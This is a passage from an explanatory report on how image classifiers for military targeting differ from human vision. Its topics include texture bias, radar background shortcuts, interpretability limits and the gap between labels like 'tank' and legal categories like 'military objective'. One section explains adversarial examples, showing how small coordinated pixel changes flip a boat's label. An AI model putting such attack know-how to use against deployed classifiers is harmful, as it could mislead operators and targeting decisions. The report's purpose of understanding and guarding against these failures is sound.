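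A study tested people and four convolutional networks on 1,280 pictures made with style transfer, which gives one image the surface appearance of another. Each picture combined the shape of one everyday category, such as boat, bear or clock, with the texture of another. People saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scored 22.1%. These figures leave out the many answers that matched neither cue.

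The preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and the share of its choices that followed shape rose to 81%. They also tested a network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones, even when it had been trained on them. Small patches are often enough to label an ordinary photograph, so training on ordinary photographs does little to make a network use the whole outline.

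Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of this experiment. First, the textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. Second, the textures filled the background as well as the object, which gave them more influence on a network that adds up evidence from every position. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second criticism by showing that removing the background texture raised the networks' shape scores without changing the object's shape.

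Burgert and colleagues damaged one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of setting two cues against each other. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 photographs, showing each photograph to the people for 0.2 seconds. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the overall shape, and using a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. A smoothing filter weakens texture but keeps most edges. The table gives accuracy on the damaged photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

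| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3, a small network | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older networks depended most on local shape, such as the form of a wheel or a wing. This doesn't entirely refute the 2018 result, because a network can need local shape to label ordinary photographs and still follow texture when the two disagree. The smoothing filter also left about half of the measured texture in place, so the figures probably understate how much the networks depend on texture. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture looks wrong, since the same ResNet-50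 design gave very different results after different training. There is much stronger evidence that many of these networks weigh cues differently from people.

Texture may matter more for overhead images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on ordinary photographs, medical images and overhead images, and the networks for overhead images relied most on texture. Many of the classes in the overhead images were types of land defined by texture, such as fields and residential areas, so the result may not hold for vehicles.

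Newer training methods have brought networks closer to human vision. CLIP nearly matched people in the table above. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks guided by language during training shifted markedly from texture to shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a ResNet-50 whose training imitated the development of human vision. The network scored 0.83 for shape on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the human range, but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the recent transformers tested use shape to separate an object from its background. The classifier can then use shape, but its label can still depend on other cues. A small drone may also lack the computing power for CLIP and have to carry something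 closer to MobileNetV3.

### Radar and infrared images

People have a lifetime of practice interpreting visible light, but many military images come from other sensors. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), for example, sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image, even at night or through cloud. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the image as lacking colour and the complete geometry of the target. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow where it blocked the beam and speckled ground around it, called clutter.

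Everyday vision can mislead an operator looking at a radar image. A flat metal plate may be very bright from one angle and almost black from another. The image places objects by their distance from the radar, so the top of a mast can appear closer to the radar than its foot. The shadow, which a novice might ignore, contains a lot of information. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which a network given only the shadows of ten types of military vehicle identified the type correctly 77% of the time.

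A thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off. A lorry with a warm engine stands out at night, but the same lorry can nearly vanish once it has stood for hours and reached the temperature of the ground. Painted markings can disappear if they are as warm as the metal around them. An operator who interprets bright patches as sunlit surfaces will misread the picture.

Radar classifiers can also fail when the viewing angle changes. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, a set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, and varied the radar's downward angle while keeping the amount of training data the same. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. When the test angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

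The network was even less accurate on vehicles that lacked training images from the test angle when other vehicles had them. With a 45-degree gap, it identified 22.4% of vehicles correctly when no class had training images from the test angle. When most classes had such images, accuracy for the few that lacked them fell to 9.0%, because the network mislabeled most of their images as vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. A military database is likely to have such gaps, with many views of common vehicles and few of a new enemy one. An operator should therefore be suspicious of a familiar label where a new type of vehicle might be present.

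### A shortcut in radar images

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar classifiers on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya checked how much a high score depends on the vehicles. A network trained on whole images, each 128 pixels square, labeled 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, while guessing would give 10%.

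The ground could reveal the vehicle because of how the images were collected. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect the echo. The contrast between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type, and the differences were much the same in the training and test images. A network could therefore learn to associate a certain kind of ground echo with a particular vehicle.

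The frames show that the ground contains a usable cue, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is also visible. To test this, Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the vehicle, the shadow and the ground with faint noise, in every combination, and calculated each region's average effect on the score for the correct class. The ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the combined effect in the eight networks they examined, and for more than the vehicle did in the four largest.

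ATRNet-STAR covers five scenes, so Shaya could test what happens to the shortcut when the ground changes. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory, an urban area and woodland. Random guessing among the 40 classes would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| What the network received | New images from the training scenes | Images from the other scenes |
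|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

An engineer who tested the network only on new images from the training scenes would have seen 96.8% accuracy and had no reason to suspect a problem. Such a test cannot reveal the shortcut, because the link between ground and vehicle is the same as in the training images, so the network can rely on the ground and still label the vehicle correctly. Adding more images from the same source makes the accuracy figure more precise but still doesn't reveal the shortcut. In the other scenes, the background misled the network, and removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

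Accuracy was still only 30.8% with the background removed, so this shortcut doesn't explain the whole drop. The network may still have used some background, though, because the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels wide and the box around a typical vehicle was 45 by 45, which left about two-thirds of the square as ground.

A network with more training on radar images still used the background. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, which had already learned from about 180,000 radar images. On an ordinary same-source test of ATRNet-STAR, it scored 91.3% on whole images, almost the same as the first network's 90.8%. With the vehicle removed, it scored 67.5%, against 63.3% for the first network, so it was better at using the background, which could not be seen from the whole-image scores.

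Training on the vehicle alone is one possible remedy. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that it gave significantly better recognition than training on vehicle and background together. In Shaya's tests on MSTAR, its results were slightly worse, 98.5% against 99.1%. That small loss doesn't count against the remedy, because using the background can raise a network's score when the test and training images come from the same source. Engineers can also look for shortcuts with heat maps that mark the influential parts of an image, but a test in new terrain directly measures the harm shortcuts cause.

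### Changes and cues that people cannot see

Ranjeev Mittu's dog that a network may classify as a rabbit after someone alters a few pixels is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly in order to change its label. A simple case shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value changes by an amount e, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the effects add up, and the score rises by

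$$\Delta s = e \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

where n is the number of pixel values and the w's are their weights. Suppose the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image run from 0 to 1 and each weight is 0.002 or −0.002. The absolute weights then sum to about 301, so a change of 0.01 in every value can move the score by 3. For the boat in the earlier example, "fast attack craft" led "fishing boat" by 2. If the weighted sum represents that lead, a change of 3 in the other direction turns it into a deficit of 1, and the label becomes "fishing boat". Each value has changed by a hundredth of its range, which a person would hardly notice.

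Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they would typically move this score by about 0.008, nearly 400 times less. A classifier that works well despite ordinary camera noise may therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate interference.

Although a deep network's scores are not a single weighted sum, a simple network whose units output zero for negative values behaves like one when changes to its input are too small to switch any unit on or off. The calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to small changes. It also assumes that the attacker knows the weights and controls every pixel. An opponent in the field would rarely have either advantage, and any change to a real object would have to work despite distance, weather and a moving camera. The risk extends beyond photographs, since Li, Yang and colleagues cite studies in which small shifts in a target's radar signature affected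 deep networks.

A network may rely on cues that are too faint for people to see but still predict the class. Suppose 10,000 pixels differ between images of two classes by 0.01 each, half of them brighter and half darker in a fixed, scattered pattern, and random noise of about 0.1 affects every pixel. A person sees only grain, because the noise in each pixel is ten times the difference. But a network that averages all 10,000 pixels with the right signs reduces the noise to 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001, a tenth of the difference. It can then separate the classes almost perfectly, even in new images, so the cue is not just an accident of the training data. The cue is also easy to attack, because changing each pixel by only 0.01 makes an image of one class match the other.

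Experiments confirm that images can contain far more information about an object's class than people use. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, redrew photographs as short vertical strokes, among other distortions. The best human observer labeled 55.3% of the stroke pictures correctly, and a large vision transformer labeled 51.2%. After training on other photographs with the same distortions, the transformer reached 93.6%. People might also have improved with comparable practice and more than a few seconds per picture.

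Some adversarial changes may exploit chance patterns in a limited training set rather than useful cues. Even a useful cue may come from the camera instead of the object, and it will then fail when the unit changes cameras. The operator can't tell these cases apart by looking, because the cue is invisible in all of them.

Conversely, a network can treat two images as equivalent when people see an obvious difference. For example, the edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 outputs 0.7 for a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and also for a row with 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. A person would see an edge in the first row and a bright stripe in the second, but the next layer receives the same number for both.

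A deep network discards much of the information in an image. If it reduces 150,528 pixel values to a representation of 2,048 numbers, a vast number of different images must share each representation. A model metamer is an image generated to match the representation of a natural one. The network gives both the same label, but training does not ensure that a person can recognise the metamer. Human vision also has metamers, such as a mixture of red and green light on a screen that looks the same as physically different pure yellow light. Images that a network treats as equivalent may not look alike to an operator.

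### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

If people and networks use different cues, they should often fail on different images. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose an operator and a network each label 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so p_e is 0.68. If both are actually right on 72 and both wrong on 12, p_o is 0.84 and κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret a κ of 0.5 between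 equally accurate observers as the value expected if one copied half the other's answers and responded independently the rest of the time.

A low κ helps anyone checking labels, because they can catch more of the network's errors. In the example, the operator would also be wrong on 12 of the 20 cases the network gets wrong, which leaves 8 to catch. With a κ of 0, the operator would be wrong on only 4 of them and could catch 16. But the network's errors would also be less like the operator's own, which may make them harder to anticipate, though whether people can learn to predict them is a separate question.

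Li, Klein and colleagues tested 19 people and a large group of networks on their distorted photographs. The best network averaged 67.5% correct, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. Yet error consistency between people and networks did not exceed about 0.45, no higher than in earlier work with older networks. Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on such pictures may now indicate less human-like vision. For example, some networks did well on objects almost entirely covered by stickers, probably by using what was left of the background.

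Part of the low overlap may come from the difference in accuracy. If a network is right 95% of the time and a person 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the person is also wrong on every image the network gets wrong. Klein and colleagues also found that κ estimates are noisy. Even with 400 images, the uncertainty interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in an influential earlier study. When they reanalysed published results, the general difference between people and networks held up, but many differences between individual networks were not statistically significant.

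In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted pictures by how hard people found them. Networks trained on both images and language had the most consistently human-like errors. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were on mildly distorted pictures, but further away on severely distorted ones. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. The study used one of the data sets that Klein and colleagues had found too small for many comparisons between individual networks. It pooled networks into families, which makes its ranking more reliable, but each level of distortion had only four human participants.

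Together with the experiments on shape, these results suggest limited progress. Some newer networks use shape more as people do and are much better at classifying poor-quality images. But a network and a person still differ in which images they get wrong more often than two people do.

These differences can make people useful even when a network is more accurate overall. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of human labels for small pictures of animals and vehicles with labels from 13 networks. The people were right about 82% of the time and the networks between 84.5% and 90%. The networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they had different designs or were trained on different people's labels. People made different mistakes from the networks, and were more accurate than them on pictures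 where the networks had low confidence. A simple method of combining human and network answers was more accurate than people alone, networks alone or pairs of networks.

This is a good reason to send low-confidence labels to a person instead of a second, similar network. But the people in this experiment looked at ordinary photographs of things like horses and ships. An operator who hasn't been trained to read radar echoes may help much less.

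## Why human concepts have no fixed place inside a network

An operator who doubts the label "tank" might ask whether the network detected a gun barrel or only churned mud. Often no single unit in the network stands for a gun barrel, so engineers cannot settle the question by looking for such a unit.

### Units with several meanings

Some units do have a clear meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes thousands of hours spent studying single units, with examples from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs. Some of InceptionV1's units respond to curves at a particular angle, and another responds to dogs' heads seen from any side. The evidence for the curve units is strong. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of these units, its response faded and the unit for the next angle began to respond. They also set the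 weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

Another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it was not responding to a subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. An engineer who traced a wrong label back to this unit could not tell from its output whether the network had detected a cat or a car. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings. Newer models have such units too. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a model that handles both images and text, in which one unit responds to circles, squares, pink and red.

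A concept can also be spread over several units. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. To tell from that layer whether an image contains a car, an engineer has to multiply each of those units' outputs by a weight and add up the results.

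A direction is a weighted combination of the outputs of a layer's units. In a layer of two units, the direction (0.6, 0.8) means 0.6 times the first output plus 0.8 times the second, so outputs of 3 and 1 give a reading of 2.6. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Inspecting every unit in a layer of 2,048 therefore covers only 2,048 of its infinitely many directions, any of which might correspond to "gun barrel".

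### The same labels from differently arranged numbers

The final step of a classifier, Wz + b, gives no reason to prefer the units to other directions. Let R be any table of numbers whose effect on z can be undone, and let R⁻¹ be the table that undoes it. Then

$$Wz = (WR^{-1})(Rz)$$

so engineers can rearrange the representation with R, adjust the weights to match, and get the same scores for every image. For the boat with a z of (3, 1), let R replace the two entries with their sum and their difference. The new representation is (4, 2).

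| Class | Original row of W | New row | New calculation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack craft | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1×4 + 0×2 + 0 = 4 |
| Fishing boat | 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5×4 − 0.5×2 + 1 = 2 |
| Patrol vessel | 1, −2 | −0.5, 1.5 | −0.5×4 + 1.5×2 + 0 = 1 |

In the new version, the first unit alone sets the score for "fast attack craft", so an engineer might well name it the attack craft unit. In the original, that score depends equally on both units. Both versions give every image the same label, so no test of the labels could show which arrangement is right.

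In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried this on AlexNet, an early network that they had trained to recognise scenes. They compared the areas of photographs where each unit responded most strongly with outlines people had drawn around 1,197 visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area shared by its responses and the outlines was more than 4% of the total area they covered, which is a low bar. They then applied a random rotation, one kind of R, to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated layer held the same information, and a matching change in the next step would have kept every label the same. Single units therefore matched human concepts much more often than random directions did, but the network's accuracy did not depend on the match.

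Much of the advantage of single units probably comes from ReLU, the rule that replaces a unit's sum with zero if it is negative. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing units before it can give a different result from mixing them after. For example, if two units have sums of 3 and −1, ReLU gives 3 and 0, and the sum and difference of those are 3 and 3. Taking the sum and difference first gives 2 and 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) showed that very few rearrangements before ReLU have an equivalent after it. Engineers can reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number, but they cannot mix them.

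Godfrey and colleagues also tested how rotation affects interpretability. In an ordinary ResNet-50, it reduced the number of units that matched a concept, as it had in AlexNet. A version trained without ReLU at the output of each block of layers had far fewer matching units to begin with, and rotating those outputs made no difference to the number. Vision transformers also pass their results between layers without a ReLU, so single entries in those lists may deserve less attention.

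Even where units matter, their roles can differ from one network to the next. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that retraining could not undo a random rotation of a network's inner layers, which did about as much damage as leaving those layers untrained. But networks trained separately from different random starting weights did not develop the same set of units. If a developer trains a new version of a military classifier from scratch, a list of what each unit represented in the old version may be useless.

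### More features than units

A layer can also store more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer units and then rebuild the list. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often present together, but when each feature was rarely present, they stored more features than they had units, in arrangements such as triangles and pentagons.

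In the triangle, three features share two units, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the coordinates for red, green and blue as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Here the same three directions stand for a gun barrel, a crane and a sail. To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's output by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the results. Each feature contributes its full strength to its own reading and −0.5 times its strength to each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. ReLU then turns negative readings into 0.

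| Present in the image | Outputs of the two units | Barrel reading | Crane reading | Sail reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrel | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrel and crane | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Barrel, crane and sail | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A barrel on its own correctly gives a reading of 1. When a crane is also present, each gives a reading of 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, so a later unit that responds only to readings above 0.6 would not respond to the barrel. When all three objects are present, their contributions cancel, so the units give the same outputs as for an empty sea. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no later calculation can tell the two cases apart.

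The arrangement works well if the features seldom occur together. If each is present in 1 image in 100, independently of the others, then 99% of the images with any of these features have only one. But features of real equipment, such as a barrel, a turret and tracks, often occur together, and storing those at 120 degrees would cause frequent errors.

Wider layers suffer much less from overlap. For n directions in a layer of m units, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

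$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

which gives 0.5 for the triangle. For 20,000 features in 2,048 units the minimum is only about 0.02. If 100 other features are present at full strength and their overlaps with the barrel are about that size, some positive and some negative, they would typically shift the barrel's reading by about 0.2. A large network could therefore store many more features than it has units and still read most of them well.

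The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A new enemy weapon is rare in the training images and critical to safety. In ordinary training, however, only a feature's effect on the loss matters, so the weapon's features may well end up sharing units with others.

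It is still uncertain how much superposition large networks contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls it a hypothesis rather than an established fact in large language models. Polysemantic units are weak evidence for superposition because they can occur without it. If two features each have their own unit, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, even though there are enough units and the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe work in which random starting weights put several features on one unit in networks that had more than enough units. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* therefore goes too far in treating a unit that responds to circles, squares, pink and red as strong evidence of superposition. The cars in InceptionV1 are a better example, because the car signal had its own unit before the next layer mixed it with dogs.

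Overlap may also help explain adversarial examples, because a small change to an image can shift the network's activity along many overlapping directions at once, and these shifts can add up in favour of one class. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 test of this idea by Stevinson and colleagues. In small artificial networks with as many units as classes, the class directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In vision transformers trained on small photographs, successful attacks followed the pattern of overlaps more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer. The transformer result is a correlation, and it doesn't show that superposition is the main reason such attacks succeed against deployed classifiers.

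### Several descriptions of one network

An engineer has to infer a layer's features from its units' outputs, and different lists of features can fit the same outputs. In the triangle, the outputs (0.5, 0.87) fit a barrel and a crane, each at strength 1. They also fit a barrel and a crane, each at strength 2, plus a sail at strength 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Choosing the shorter list is sensible, but it assumes that few features are present at once.

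The directions are also unknown in a real network. One list of directions might have an entry for "gun barrel", another might have "barrel pointing left" and "barrel pointing right", and a third might have "long thin object" and "bare metal". All three could reproduce the layer's outputs about equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They then tested how many of those directions sparse autoencoders, programs that search for such directions, could find. Two versions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, even counting approximate matches. Another version found 99.9% of them. The researchers could check these results because they knew the correct directions, which nobody knows for a military classifier. Without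 that check, the first two versions' success in reproducing the data would have looked like success in finding its features.

The claim that a network "uses the concept of a gun barrel" therefore depends on one way of describing the network. Anyone who makes this claim should say which direction in a layer's output space they mean, how they found it, and whether another method also finds it. Some facts hold under every description. For example, if changing a layer's outputs from one set of values to another changes the label from "tank" to "lorry", it does so whatever axes an engineer uses to write down the values.

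### Decoding a concept and relying on it

To check whether a layer contains information about barrels, engineers can collect images with and without barrels, record the layer's outputs, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does well on new images, the concept can be decoded from that layer, though the rest of the network may not use it.

For instance, suppose the boat's representation has a third entry that is 1 if the boat has a gun barrel and 0 if it does not. A probe could read this entry perfectly. If every class has a weight of 0 for it, the scores remain 4, 2 and 1 with or without the barrel. A second network is the same except that "fast attack craft" has a weight of 3 for the entry and a fixed number of −3 instead of 0. If the boat has a barrel, its scores are still 4, 2 and 1. But if an engineer sets the entry to 0, the score for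 "fast attack craft" falls to 1 and the label becomes "fishing boat". A probe would give the same result for both networks, though only the second relies on the barrel.

Probes can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a study of networks that process chess moves, in which a probe on a network with random weights scored 0.89 out of 1 at telling whether a player could still castle. It scored this well because the ability to castle is correlated with the number of moves played. A probe for gun barrels might similarly rely on something correlated with them, such as desert ground.

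To find out whether the network relies on a concept, engineers have to intervene in its computation. They run an image with a barrel through the network up to the chosen layer. There they remove the barrel's direction from the layer's outputs, or replace the value along it with the value from a similar image without a barrel, and then run the remaining layers. If the score for "tank" drops, they repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance might lower the score. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, and an intervention that changes the network's behaviour through the expected route supports one near the top.

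Overlap makes this test harder to interpret. In the triangle example, a barrel and a crane together give outputs of (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting 0.5 along the barrel's direction sets the barrel's reading to 0 and leaves (0, 0.87), but it also raises the crane's reading from 0.5 to 0.75. If the label then changes, the cause could be the lower barrel reading or the higher crane reading.

An intervention can also change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Suppose the input is 1 for an image with a barrel and 0 for one without. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. With a barrel, the units are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. An engineer then tests the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, by replacing the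 value along that direction with the value from an image without a barrel. This subtracts 0.5 from each of the two units, leaving 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output falls to 0. The barrel signal normally reaches the output through unit 3, which the edit doesn't change. The output falls only because the edit gives unit 2 a value that it never has in normal use, so the test doesn't show that the network normally relies on that direction.

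Even this conclusion depends on treating the three units as the network's real parts. The same study rewrites the network in rotated axes so that the tested direction becomes a single unit, and that unit carries the whole signal.

Engineers can edit the image instead of choosing a direction, as Li, Yang and colleagues did when they replaced vehicles in radar images with noise. If painting out the barrel changes the label, the barrel's pixels mattered. The network may still have responded to them as a dark line or a patch of texture, so it could fail on a barrel under camouflage netting.

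### How orderly the concepts are

Many researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions, and that the reading along a direction gives the concept's strength. They have good reasons to expect this for some concepts. The final step of a classifier can only take weighted sums, so training pushes earlier layers to arrange the classes so that weighted sums can separate them. In the chess study, probes that used only weighted sums scored 0.98 at recovering the positions of the pieces from a trained network. The curve units in InceptionV1 are also orderly.

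This evidence supports the claim that some concepts are directions, but it doesn't show that all of them are, and there are plausible exceptions. The angle of a gun barrel seen from above returns to its start at 360 degrees, so 359 degrees is close to 1 degree. A reading along one direction would put these two angles at opposite ends of a scale, whereas two units can place all the angles around a circle. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models that found quantities arranged along curves and concepts that took up several dimensions.

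*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO, a vision model that learns from images without labels, using a list of 32,000 directions extracted from its representations. The concepts were spread over many units, and their arrangement did not fit a simple model in which only a few nearly independent directions are active at a time. To classify images, DINO relied partly on "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond to the parts of an image outside an object. An operator has no everyday word for such a feature and would be unlikely to guess that it contributed to a label.

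The study proposes that each patch's representation is a mixture of landmark points, so a concept occupies a bounded region instead of extending without limit along a direction. The evidence for this is preliminary. If the proposal is right, an engineer who tests a concept by adding more and more of its direction will eventually push the representation out of that region, and then measure how the network responds to numbers that no real image would produce.

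## Why learned classes differ from the categories operators need

Knowing that an object is a tank may not be enough for an operator to decide whether to attack it, watch it or ignore it. This would be true even if engineers found a direction for "tank" inside the network and confirmed, by intervening on it, that the label depended on it.

### Labels, learned groups and operational categories

In late 2020, the 18th Airborne Corps held the first of the Scarlet Dragon exercises in which it developed the Maven Smart System. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open. They passed the data to a Marine missile system, which struck the tank. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) dates this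 first test-fire to December.

The inflatable was a deliberate stand-in for a real tank. The exercises build up to live fire at what Probasco calls practice targets, so an algorithm that detected the inflatable did what the exercise required. In a war, the same detection could waste a missile, even though the image and the label might be identical.

The label list is the set of classes the designers chose. It may include "tank" but have no entry for inflatable copies. The learned group is the set of images the network gives a particular label, and for "tank" it may include anything with the right outline or texture from above. The operational category is the set of objects that call for a particular action, such as "enemy tank able to fight". More training can bring the learned group closer to the label, but it doesn't change the list to match the operational category.

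| Object seen from above | Likely label | What it is to a commander at war |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank with its crew | Tank | A threat |
| Allied tank | Tank | A force to protect |
| Inflatable tank | Tank | A decoy |
| Lorry carrying shells to enemy guns | Lorry | A possible target |
| Lorry carrying flour to a town | Lorry | A civilian vehicle |

A network can learn "tank" well because the category is largely a matter of appearance. "Hostile", "combatant" and "military objective" are much harder to learn. Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can meet this test while troops fire from it and stop meeting it once they leave, though its roof looks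 the same throughout. A soldier who surrenders is protected from attack but wears the same uniform as before.

A classifier given only an image cannot distinguish people who look the same in it. Suppose 100 images look alike to the camera, and 70 of them show fighters while 30 show farmers carrying tools. The best possible rule labels all 100 "fighter" and is wrong about 30 people. More training data would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

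Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, make a similar argument about self-driving cars. Someone is a cyclist because they ride a wheeled vehicle and propel it by their own effort, whatever it looks like. A network trained on images alone therefore can't be perfectly accurate, because some cyclists look unusual and some people who look like cyclists aren't cycling. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that a person reasoning about cyclists also has only visual evidence, but they answer that the person can keep asking new questions about the image, such as whether the odd shape on the frame is a bunch of flowers, and can draw on everything else they know. An operator can also ask for data from another sensor, an earlier image or a report from the ground.

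They also suggest that a car could act on several possible labels at once. If a calibrated classifier gives a person walking a bicycle 0.55 for "cyclist", 0.40 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "car", the car can choose an action that is safe for both cyclists and pedestrians. They acknowledge that this works only if such an action exists. There may be none when the labels are "fighter" and "farmer", because holding fire protects a farmer but may expose friendly troops to a fighter.

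A network trained with the label "hostile" may still not learn the category operators need. The people who label the training images may use intelligence reports or what the people pictured did later, and the network receives neither. It is then likely to rely on shortcuts, such as clothing or the kind of street. Labelers may also disagree in ways that more labeling can't resolve. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, point out that some questions have several "ground truths", because groups of people hold incompatible views about the right answer. If one army's analysts treat any armed man as hostile and another's wait for a threatening act, a network trained on both sets of labels learns a mixture that neither army would endorse. In Eichler and Thompson's scenario of three men with a 59% chance of being hostile, the soldier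 would need to know whose definition of "hostile" the 59% refers to.

### Where a network draws its lines

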